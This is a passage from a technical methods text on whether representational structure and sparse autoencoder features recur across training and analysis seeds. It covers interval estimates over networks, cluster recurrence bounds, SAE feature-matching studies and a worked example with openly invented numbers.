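Treating the 45 pairs as independent gives a variance of (2α² + ε²)/45 instead. With α and ε both equal to 0.05, this gives a standard error of 0.013, while the correct value is 0.032, so the confidence interval would be 2.5 times too narrow. Testing more inputs doesn't reduce the first term of the correct variance, so the 499,500 distances in an RDM cannot make up for a small number of networks.

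One solution is to leave out each network in turn. With ten networks, this gives ten averages, each over the 36 remaining pairs, and

standard error = √(0.9 × sum of squared deviations of the ten averages from their mean)

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* calculated intervals by leaving out one model at a time. For the next-token models, the mean brain-map correlation in the first layer was 0.87, with a 95 percent interval from 0.79 to 0.94.

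Another solution is to resample networks. The researcher draws ten networks with replacement, averages the agreement over their pairs, and repeats this a few thousand times. Some draws contain the same network twice, and the researcher should exclude pairs that match a network with itself, because their agreement is always perfect. About one pair in ten is like this, so including them would raise the average from a true value of 0.70 to 0.73.

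With three networks neither method is reliable, and the best option is to report all three values. Comparing every network with a single reference makes every value depend on that reference. Van der Wal and colleagues, for example, measured how well each seed's answers agreed with those of seed 0, so an unusual seed 0 would lower all the values.

### How often a cluster appears

Researchers often want to know whether a particular cluster appears in other runs. They first set a rule for counting it as present, such as a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.75 with some cluster in the other run. They exclude the run where they found the cluster from the count, because the cluster was certain to be there.

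If a cluster occurs in a share p of all possible training runs, the chance that n new runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest share that is still compatible with never finding the cluster again:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With five runs, a cluster found in one run and missing from the other four could still occur in up to 53 percent of runs, so its absence does not show that it was a rare accident. By the same reasoning, a cluster also found in the other four could occur in as few as 47 percent.

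| Total runs | Missing from all the others: occurs in at most | Present in all the others: occurs in at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 28% | 72% |
| 25 | 12% | 88% |

To show that a cluster occurs in at least 95 percent of runs, a researcher would need to find it in all 59 of 59 new runs. Mixed results are even less precise. The four significant brain matches in ten grammar models are compatible with a true rate from 12 to 74 percent.

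A run that went wrong during training can also distort the count. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. They found two among the 50, both with 410 million parameters, and these were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. The accuracy rule cannot work with five runs, because no value in a set of five can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, but loss curves are useful with any number of runs. The researcher should decide which runs to exclude before looking at their clusters, and report the result with and without them.

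### Matching on some items and scoring on others

Looking for a cluster's closest counterpart in another run inflates the score unless the researcher scores the match on separate items, as *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) did with odd- and even-numbered objects. Its 32 runs all analyzed the same trained image network, so they tested the analysis seed. The method works equally well for two trained networks:

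1. Run both networks on the same inputs and cluster each network's representations.
2. Randomly divide the inputs into a matching half and a scoring half, keeping inputs from the same document together.
3. On the matching half, pair each cluster of the first network with the cluster of the second that has the highest Jaccard similarity.
4. Keep these pairs and compute their Jaccard similarities on the scoring half.
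5. Swap the halves, repeat with new divisions, and average the results.

The inflation is largest when there are few objects. Suppose a researcher uses 50 objects to look for the counterpart of one dimension among 100 unrelated dimensions. The best of the 100 correlations will be about 0.35 by chance. On 50 other objects, the correlation for that same pair will be zero on average. With 5,000 objects, the best chance correlation would be about 0.035.

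Scoring on separate items leaves some chance agreement, so the shuffled baseline is still necessary. Two unrelated clusters that each contain half the items have an expected Jaccard similarity of about 0.33, whichever items the researcher uses.

With three or more runs, the matches can be inconsistent. For example, the tool cluster in run A may match a cluster in run B, and that cluster may match one in run C, but the best match in C for A's tool cluster may be a different cluster. This often means that one run splits a group that another keeps whole. The researcher should then compare the full groupings instead of counting the cluster as present or absent.

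The 2024 study scored its 32 runs for reproducibility and used the highest-scoring one for its main results. This is a sensible way to choose an example, but the best run's score overstates how reproducible a typical run is, so the average over all runs is the figure to report.

### When only one trained model exists

For most large models, only one training run is available. Repeating the analysis of that run with new seeds tests the analysis method, but not whether the result would recur with a different training seed. Comparing checkpoints from the same run doesn't test this either, because they can agree closely on structure that no other run would produce. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, each network settled into its own arrangement after about 50 of 350 epochs and stayed closer to its own earlier states than to the other networks.

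*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* found that one image network organized objects more by their appearance, while people organized them more by meaning. The researchers repeated the analysis on four other existing networks with different designs or training methods and found the same difference from people in all of them. This supports the general claim more strongly than four new seeds would have, because far more than the seed varied. A failure would have been harder to interpret, since the design, the training data or the seed could each have caused it. Testing different networks also suits broad claims better than specific ones, because two designs may share a general tendency but few individual dimensions.

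A third option is to train small versions of the model from several seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training followed similar stages at all five model sizes they studied, which supports this approach. But both of their outlier runs were at the largest size, so training only small versions would not have revealed them. The blocks of similar layers that Nguyen and colleagues studied appear only in networks that are large relative to their training set. Small networks trained on the same photographs had no blocks, but developed them on smaller datasets. A researcher who scales down the model may therefore need to scale down the data too.

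If none of this is possible, the researcher can still make a claim about the one model, but the claim must name that model and not "language models" in general. Such a claim is enough for monitoring the model, which only requires clusters that hold up on new inputs. The researcher has to repeat the checks whenever the developer retrains it.

### What all the seeds share

Networks that differ only in their seed have the same architecture, training data and preprocessing, so any of these can produce the same misleading structure in every run. A network trained on the chest X-rays described at the start could learn to detect the chest drains whatever its initial weights. The cluster of drains might then replicate perfectly, but that would not be evidence that the networks recognize a collapsed lung.

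One version of Yamaguchi and Matsuo's network produced a wood map in which a straight line crossed the growth rings near the edge of the piece. The line ran in the direction the scanner had moved, so they suspect that the measuring equipment caused it. A version trained with added noise did not clearly show the line. All their training runs used the same scans, so if the scanner did leave a line in the data, further seeds could keep reproducing it. Turning the wood by 90 degrees and scanning it again would be a better test than training with more seeds, because a line from the scanner would then cross the wood in a different direction.

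More generally, the researcher should change whatever might have caused the structure. Training networks on separate halves of the data can show whether the structure depends on particular examples. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, training on entirely different images of the same categories changed the representations about as much as changing the seed did, so individual training images did not explain the remaining agreement between networks. But both sets of images came from one collection, so a peculiarity of the whole collection could have affected every network, and only data from another source would reveal it.

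## Repeating sparse autoencoder features across seeds

A researcher using k-means can add restarts until repeated clusterings of one network nearly agree. Restarting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) means training it again, and two SAEs trained on the same network can learn very different features.

### Two seeds, two tests

The network stays fixed while an SAE trains on its activations. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

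z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z holds one nonnegative activation per feature, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The rows of W_enc are the encoder vectors, and the columns of W_dec are the decoder vectors. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping most of z at zero. A ReLU SAE pushes activations toward zero by penalizing their sum (an L1 penalty), while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each input. Many dictionaries can be local optima of this objective, so the random starting weights affect which one training reaches.

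| Test | What differs | What agreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Several SAEs on one network | SAE seed (an analysis seed) | The features depend little on the SAE's starting weights |
| One SAE on each of several networks | Training seed, and usually the SAE seed too | Separately trained networks yield the same features |

People often cite results from the first test as if they came from the second. *PhysSAE* separates the two by training three SAEs on every network. Matched features from different SAE seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35. However, the study also measured how localized causal effects are, and this measure was stable across networks trained from different seeds.

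Starting SAEs from the same seed can also make their features seem more reproducible than they are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same random seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching features between neighboring layers depended on this shared seed.

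### How many features two SAEs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one feedforward block of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. They counted a feature as shared if the Hungarian algorithm paired it with the same feature in the other SAE whether it matched encoder or decoder vectors, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both.

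Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, 30 percent were shared. Most cosine similarities were either high or low, so a threshold between the two groups is reasonable.

Chance matches add almost nothing to such counts. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of the Pythia-70m dictionaries they were comparing, and no feature then had a match with a cosine of 0.7.

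Training more SAEs recovers some of the missing features. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as SAEs were added, and a formula in which it levels off above zero fitted better than one in which it reaches zero.

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even when similar numbers of features were active.

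This helps explain why earlier work was more optimistic. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that ordinary ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 learned similar features from different seeds. When they trained SAEs only to preserve the network's final output, the features differed greatly between seeds, apparently because many dictionaries can preserve the output equally well. When they also required the activations in later layers to stay the same, the features became similar again.

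### Good explanations for features that do not recur

Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each feature and scored how well the explanation predicted which texts would activate it. The average score was 0.72. One feature of the first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the second SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and their alignment was 0.10.

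Features found by more of the SAEs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. A feature with no match in another SAE can therefore still be meaningful, and one dictionary is not a complete list of the interpretable features in a layer. A developer who finds no feature for deception in one SAE might find one in an SAE trained with a different seed.

### Estimating how often a feature reappears

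Two SAEs can only classify a feature as matched or unmatched. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For every feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7:

reappearance probability = SAEs with a match / 95

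The mean was about 0.75. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the SAEs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The researchers call these groups stable and unstable. With 95 comparisons, a probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so most features between the two groups are not stable features that scored low by chance.

They then tested how much each group matters by setting features to zero. Unstable features are active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and tend to be weaker, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable features reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, much less than removing the stable ones did. The effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions followed the same pattern.

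Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Typical explanations of unstable features mention fragments such as "wr" at the start of a word, while those of stable features mention the phrase "no longer" or words for peace and calmness. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the explanations for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 percent accuracy.

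With more training data, the share of unstable features fell at first but leveled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion tokens. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. Enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 22 to 9 percent in layer 4 of GPT-2 but increased it from 6 to 47 percent in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The decline with size that Paulo and Belrose observed is therefore not a general rule.

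Few researchers have the resources to train 96 SAEs. Lim and colleagues trained three per setting and used six statistics of a single SAE to predict which features would recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the predictor ranked the stable one higher 87 percent of the time. The best single statistic was how close a feature's decoder vector lies to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what they had expected.

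Such predictions can help a researcher decide which features to examine first, but they are less useful when the SAE's settings change. The share of features found in all three SAEs was 64 percent with k = 64 and 56 percent with k = 128, but only 3 percent with k = 256, where most features were hardly ever active.

### A fixed plane with movable axes

Some features may fail to recur because several sets of directions describe the same region equally well. Suppose a layer places the twelve months evenly around a circle in a plane, with January at 0 degrees, February at 30 degrees, and so on. An SAE has three features for this plane, the minimum needed to represent every point in it, because feature activations can't be negative.

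One SAE might learn the directions of January, May and September, which are 120 degrees apart, and represent February as a mixture of January and May. Another might learn March, July and November, and represent February as a mixture of November and March. Both reconstruct all twelve months exactly, and their average L1 penalties are equal because one solution is the other rotated by 60 degrees. Nothing in the data favors either solution, so which one an SAE learns depends on its starting weights.

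Every feature's closest counterpart in the other SAE is 60 degrees away, with a cosine of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, none of the features would count as recurring. But both sets of features span the same plane, so their subspace agreement is 1. The data determine the plane, because a dictionary that left it could no longer reconstruct the months. The data would also determine the feature directions if the layer used only the directions of January, May and September, because the first SAE would then need just one active feature per input, while the second would need two.

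Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of about 59 to 65 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable features. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also captured most of the variation among another SAE's unstable features, almost as much as that SAE's own main directions did.

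Subspaces this large overlap a lot by chance. A random subspace of 460 dimensions would capture 60 percent of the squared length of a typical vector in this layer. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors in one SAE. It worked almost as well on another SAE, so unstable features tend to lie in the same part of the space in both.

They also created artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a language model.

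The same mechanism could produce false matches if a second SAE happens to have a direction close enough to pass the threshold. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched features are active. For stable features with k = 64, the activations of a feature and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Most of these matches are therefore genuine. The test covered only stable features, so it isn't evidence against shared subspaces as an explanation for the unstable ones.

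### Why 42 percent and 0.75 are not comparable

The 42 percent in one study and the 75 percent in the other are both shares of matched features, because a mean reappearance probability of 0.75 implies that, on average, another SAE contains matches for 75 percent of the features. The number of SAEs therefore doesn't prevent a comparison, but the studies differ in almost everything else, which makes comparing the two figures directly unreliable.

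| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | One feedforward block | Residual stream (the running total passed between layers) |
| Features per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Vectors that must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Pairing | One-to-one | Best match |

The type of pairing explains little, because both studies also tried the other type and got almost the same result. The network and the dictionary size are also unlikely to explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, and in layer 7, 57 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs. The mean reappearance probability in that layer is therefore at least 0.57 × 0.95 = 0.54, still above 0.42. The remaining possible causes are the requirement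 that encoder vectors match, the SAEs' place in the network and the training data.

A researcher can separate the effect of the rule from that of the setting by applying several rules to the same SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does this with three scores: the mean cosine of the best matches, the share of best matches above 0.7, and the share of features whose encoder and decoder matchings agree, which is stricter. However, the paper ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts two opposite directions as a perfect match. This overstates the agreement between SAE features, because a feature can add its direction but not subtract it.

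Some figures are far lower than the two above. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted features that are each other's nearest neighbor across two seeds and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Before pruning, 2.7 percent of features for a Gemma 3 model and 2.3 percent for a Llama model met this rule. A report of SAE reproducibility should therefore give the matching rule, the dictionary size, k and the amount of training data along with the percentage.

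### Whether matched features do the same thing

A researcher who edits a network by removing a feature needs to know whether removing its match from another SAE would have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by removing each feature in a matched pair separately and comparing the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first feature.

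Between 12 and 70 percent of the pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder vectors had stayed random.

A formula for the layer where the edit takes place shows why a cosine of 0.7 is a weak requirement:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations over all image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features are active on the same patches with equal strength, ρ and r are both 1. With c = 0.7, the error is then 0.60, above the limit of 0.25. The pair would pass only if c were at least 0.875.

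Matching decoder vectors are not enough either. Li reassigned the encoder vectors within a copy of an SAE while leaving the decoder vectors in place. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed. The error at the edited layer is worth reporting alongside any cosines. It predicted the result of the full test with mistakes on at most 1.3 percent of pairs, and measuring it doesn't require running the later layers.

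### Moving an SAE to a separately trained network

The comparisons so far used several SAEs on one network. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on each of nine Pythia-70m networks that started from different seeds. At least 99 percent of features in the middle layers had a match with a decoder cosine above 0.5. The best matches had a mean cosine of 0.91 to 0.93.

McCann then applied the first network's SAE to the other networks' activations and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. From the third layer on, the average was negative, so the SAE did worse than predicting the mean.

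Aligning the other network's activations with the first network's by an orthogonal Procrustes rotation before applying the SAE raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. A rotation leaves the kernel unchanged, so two networks can have similar kernels even if an SAE can't be moved directly from one to the other.

The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give 32.00. Their rotation angles also matched those of random rotations.

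Matching decoders are hard to reconcile with a random rotation. An SAE's decoder outputs vectors in the same coordinates as its encoder's input, so rotating the activations should rotate both the encoder and decoder vectors. If a feature points along u in the first network, its counterpart in the second should point along the rotated version of u. A random rotation in 512 dimensions makes the two nearly perpendicular. The closest of 4,096 unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.16, not 0.91. Lim and colleagues used the same network design, and their random rotations also left no matches above 0.7.

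McCann explains the puzzle by saying that the decoder vectors align while the encoder reads from a rotated frame. This restates the two results, and the paper does not explain how both can be true when each SAE reconstructs its own network's activations well.

One possible cause is that the SAEs all started from the same random decoder vectors, and so agreed before any training. To test this, a researcher could start the SAEs from different vectors, leave out inactive features, and compare the decoders before and after applying R. If the networks differ by a random rotation, the cosines should be near chance before applying R and high afterward.

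The recovery in explained variance is also weaker evidence for common features than it seems. McCann ran a similar experiment on a much smaller network that processes sequences of brackets. The SAE reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations almost as well as it reconstructed the activations themselves, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 for the noise. So a rotation could score highly just by aligning the main directions of variation.

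Comparing when features are active is more informative. When McCann ran the same SAE on two Pythia networks, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two networks was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Even after the rotation, only 15 to 51 percent of features had a correlation above 0.5, so many features still behaved differently in the second network.

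McCann also set four numerical gates for explanations of the small network, and admits that three of them pass by construction when applied to a single training run. One compares the network's weights with a specification copied from those same weights. The other two compare measured effects with predictions from a method that must mathematically give the same numbers. Only the fourth gate, for behavior, could fail, and the result missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. In comparisons between training seeds, the weight gate failed for all four pairs, and so did the two effect gates, which had become a single measurement. Before using a gate, a researcher should make sure that a wrong explanation would fail it.

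### Retraining one stage at a time

When an analysis has several trained stages, retraining them separately can show which stage the variation comes from. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, studied a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, keeping the network fixed. Their SAE learns 1,280 concepts, each defined by a set of clinical variables, such as blood pressure, and by periods of time. A selector trained afterwards picks the concepts that matter most for each patient's prediction.

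| Retrained | Measure of agreement | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary and selector | Decoder cosine | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Dictionary and selector | Agreement on the top-ranked concepts (NDCG) | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Dictionary only | Decoder cosine | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Dictionary only | Correlation of concept activity across patients | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Selector only | Overlap of the 64 selected concepts (Jaccard) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
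| Selector only | Rank correlation of importance scores | 0.87 | about 0 |

The two decoder cosines are nearly equal, as expected, because the dictionary finishes training before the selector starts. The selector is fairly consistent when the dictionary stays the same. A Jaccard similarity of 0.71 means two selectors agree on about 53 of their 64 concepts. Agreement on the important concepts looks much lower when the dictionary changes too. The two scores measure agreement differently, so we can't subtract one from the other, but they suggest that most of the variation comes from the dictionary. Averaging over more selectors would do little to reduce that variation.

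Yeo and colleagues also compared SAEs from different networks, which they could do because the decoder weights refer to clinical variables that all the networks share, rather than to units. The decoder cosines were 0.71 to 0.80, at least about as high as between SAE seeds on one network. Concept activity across patients had a lower correlation, 0.11 to 0.25. The researchers conclude that the groups of variables come largely from the data, while their timing and importance depend more on the network. A high decoder cosine here is therefore weak evidence about what any particular network learned.

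### When a method is built to agree

Several methods are designed to make SAE features more consistent. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called ConSDL, which has no encoder. For each input, it finds the sparse combination of decoder vectors that best reconstructs the activation, then updates the decoder vectors. It also penalizes features that are active together and point in similar directions.

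On two vision and two language models, matched decoder vectors from different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of 0.84, and their activations had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 percent above the average of six kinds of SAE, and 1.9 and 13.3 percent above the best competitor on each score.

Other methods also make features more consistent across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that had reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Without this procedure, only 0.3 percent of the features in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK SAEs with about as many active features.

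Agreement across seeds can increase without the features reflecting real structure. A method that always started from the same vectors and never changed them would produce perfect agreement but reveal nothing about the network. This is a practical concern for archetypal SAEs, which build their features from examples in the training data. Li cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the stability of these SAEs to how they are initialized and to the score used to measure stability.

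Duplicate features can also raise the score, because a feature with many copies is easier to match. When Choi and colleagues left out the penalty on similar features for one vision model, 5,564 of the 12,288 features were near-duplicates and the mean cosine between seeds was 0.85. With the penalty, only one duplicate remained and the cosine fell to 0.78.

The best evidence for ConSDL comes from artificial data with a known dictionary. Methods and settings that gave more consistent decoder vectors also recovered the true vectors better, with a correlation of 0.90. For activations, the correlation was 0.99. But these data were sums of a few fixed directions, as the method assumes. If a layer arranges some concepts in a circle, like the months, no single set of axes is correct, even if a method always returns the same one. Choi and colleagues accept that consistency alone does not show that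 a method has recovered the truth.

ConSDL had mixed results on tests that don't depend on consistency. Choi and colleagues used a few features at a time to recognize known categories in images and text. With one feature, ConSDL was clearly best on one of the four models, but with five it was slightly behind the best SAE on all four.

Another control is to run the method on a network with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with ordinary TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although many features still had convincing explanations. The features' recurrence in the trained network therefore depended on something the network had learned. A method designed for consistency should pass the same test, because if its features recur just as often in the random network, the agreement comes from the method.

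## Deciding from the three results together

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher studies how one layer of a small language model represents 200 common words, using 100 sentences per word. The kernel has a clear pattern, and the researcher wants to claim that all models trained this way have the same pattern. Testing the claim takes six steps.

### The order of work

1. State the claim and its level. This claim covers the full kernel and every model trained this way, so it will need other training seeds.
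2. Fix the scores and thresholds. The researcher chooses the RDM correlation and requires a reliability of at least 0.80. The kernel will count as replicated if the corrected agreement is above 0.80, partly replicated from 0.40 to 0.80, and not replicated below 0.40.
3. Measure the floor. Pairs of untrained networks have an average RDM correlation of 0.02.
4. Measure reliability. The kernels from two halves of the sentences correlate at 0.82, or 0.90 after the Spearman-Brown correction.
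5. Compute the ceiling. Two kernels that each have a reliability of 0.90 can correlate at 0.90 at most.
6. Compare training seeds. The researcher trains four more networks, gives each its own sentences, and confirms that their reliability is also 0.90. The ten pairs of networks correlate at 0.45 on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.39 to 0.51. Dividing by the ceiling gives a corrected agreement of 0.50, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.57.

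The researcher states the claim first because it determines which scores are suitable. The researcher also has to set the thresholds before taking measurements, or they could be adjusted to fit the results. The floor of a score such as CKA depends on the layer and the inputs, so the researcher can fix a rule instead of a number, for example that agreement must be at least halfway from the floor to perfect agreement.

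The floor comes before reliability because a score with a high floor makes any kernel look reliable. Reliability comes before the ceiling because the ceiling is computed from it. The ceiling comes before the comparison between networks because it shows whether that comparison can distinguish the outcomes named in step 2. If the ceiling were 0.15, the comparison probably could not distinguish them.

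Comparing training seeds comes last because it takes the most compute. Each of the 25 BERT models that Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released in *The MultiBERTs* took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's AI chips, while adding sentences or shuffling a kernel takes very little compute. A failed comparison is also hard to interpret without a reliability estimate. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) makes this point about crop trials, where an explanation fitted in one year may fail in the next, either because it does not hold in the new year or because the quantity it explains is too hard to estimate in any year. Measuring reliability separately helps to distinguish these two causes.

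### Reading the numbers alone and together

| Number | Tempting conclusion | Why the number is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 0.90 | Models trained this way arrange words like this | Both halves come from one network |
| Agreement across seeds of 0.45, against a floor of 0.02 | The networks learned the same arrangement | A little common structure is enough to beat the floor |
| Agreement across seeds of 0.45, with no ceiling | The kernel is mostly noise | Only a tenth of its variance is noise |
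| Ceiling of 0.90 | The finding is trustworthy | The ceiling describes the measurements, not the agreement |
| Corrected agreement of 0.50 | Half of the stable structure recurs | 0.05 divided by 0.10 also gives 0.50, but with far more uncertainty |

Together, the numbers divide the variance of the kernel's entries into three parts. The choice of sentences accounts for 0.10, structure common to the networks for 0.45, and structure that is stable within each network but differs between them for the remaining 0.45. The low floor means little of the agreement would arise without training.

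The whole interval lies in the range that the rule from step 2 counts as partly replicated. The researcher has to give up the original claim but can say that models trained this way share about half of the stable pattern.

The researcher can describe the common part by averaging the kernels of the five networks, which cancels much of what is specific to each. The formula for adding more sentences also applies to adding networks, and it predicts that this average would correlate at about 0.80 with the average of five new networks. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* ran a similar check on its brain maps, repeatedly dividing ten training runs into two groups of five and correlating the group averages. An average kernel describes what the training tends to produce, but it may not exactly match the kernel of any single network.

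The researcher could also test whether the broad categories recur even though the arrangement within them does not. But the researcher would be choosing this test after the full kernel fell short, so a firm conclusion about the broad categories requires new networks.

### Five outcomes and what to test next

The example numbers in this table are also invented.

| Outcome | Example | Likely explanations | Next test |
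|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable but not replicated | Reliability 0.90, across seeds 0.05 | Structure specific to one run; different extreme inputs dominating each network; wrong layers compared | Remove the extreme inputs, compare other layers, then try a coarser level |
| Replicated at a coarse level only | Full kernel 0.45, category centers 0.88 | Training fixes the categories but not the details; several sets of features describe one subspace | Repeat the coarse comparison on new seeds, with its own floor |
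| Unreliable within a network | Reliability 0.30 | Too few sentences; tied clusterings; no structure | Change only the analysis seed, then add sentences |
| Agreement across seeds above reliability | Across seeds 0.85, reliability 0.70 | The networks share errors because they processed the same sentences; best of many layers reported; reliability underestimated | Give each network its own sentences and repeat the layer selection on shuffled data |
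| Everything near a low ceiling | Reliability 0.15, across seeds 0.14, corrected 0.93 | Measurements too noisy to reveal differences | Add sentences until the ceiling is high enough |

For example, the effects of added text that Zhang and colleagues measured were reliable but did not recur, although they compared different models instead of different seeds.

Networks can agree only at a coarse level because of how they were trained. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Stretching the compressed representation doesn't change the output if the last layer undoes the stretch, so the task doesn't determine the distances between inputs. Without regularization, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99, however much data they had, though the same runs reliably agreed on the subspace with at least 4,096 training samples.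 When they added weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the distances agreed too.

Training runs can also match in when a component develops but differ in where. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* followed attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia model. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, and their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size. But the layer where these heads formed varied, and in the smallest models it was sometimes the third and sometimes the fourth.

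If two networks' kernels each have a reliability of 0.70 and their true values are identical, they would correlate at 0.70 when estimated from separate samples of sentences. A correlation above the reliability, such as 0.85, would require their errors to correlate at 0.50. That is plausible only if the networks processed the same or very similar sentences.

When the ceiling is low, a corrected agreement of 0.93 is almost worthless, because a small error in the estimated reliability would change it greatly. Raising the reliability from 0.15 to 0.80 would take about 23 times as much data, or 2,300 sentences per word instead of 100. If that is impractical, the researcher should report that the comparison was inconclusive.

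### Thresholds are conventions

Many SAE studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. No theory supports that threshold, and the share of features that meet it depends heavily on other settings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match across seeds was 92 percent for an SAE with 512 features, 87 percent for one with 4,096 and 55 percent for one with 32,768. The largest SAE also had twice as many features active at a time, so dictionary size may not explain the whole drop.

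Older fields have had the same problem. Lance, Butts and Michels, in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, traced four popular cutoffs to the works cited for them and found only partial support. Cutoffs can also distort published results. Psychologists often require Cronbach's alpha, a measure of a test's reliability, to be at least 0.70. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach’s Alpha Values at .70* searched three very large collections of published values for signs that researchers adjust or select their results to meet such cutoffs, and found an unusual excess of values at 0.70.

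The choice of threshold can affect whether networks appear to differ. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to a language task. They replaced the activations of a set of heads with those from another input and counted how often the model's answer changed to match that input. Five models that differed only in their seed all needed two heads at one threshold for this success rate, but at a threshold of 0.95, some needed two and others three.

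The researcher should therefore repeat the analysis at several thresholds, such as cosines of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and show every result. The study of attention heads in Pythia similarly used thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3 to estimate when attention to the previous token began to rise sharply in each training run, then averaged the estimates.

Intervals show whether a result is clearly on one side of a threshold. Sellam and colleagues propose resampling both the training seeds and the test items, so that the interval covers the uncertainty from both. Analysis seeds add uncertainty too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated each evaluation in a public benchmark five times on the same SAE. The benchmark's score for automatic explanations averaged 0.839, and a difference between two single runs had to be at least 0.016 to be trustworthy. Some other scores varied by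 16 to 39 percent of their average.

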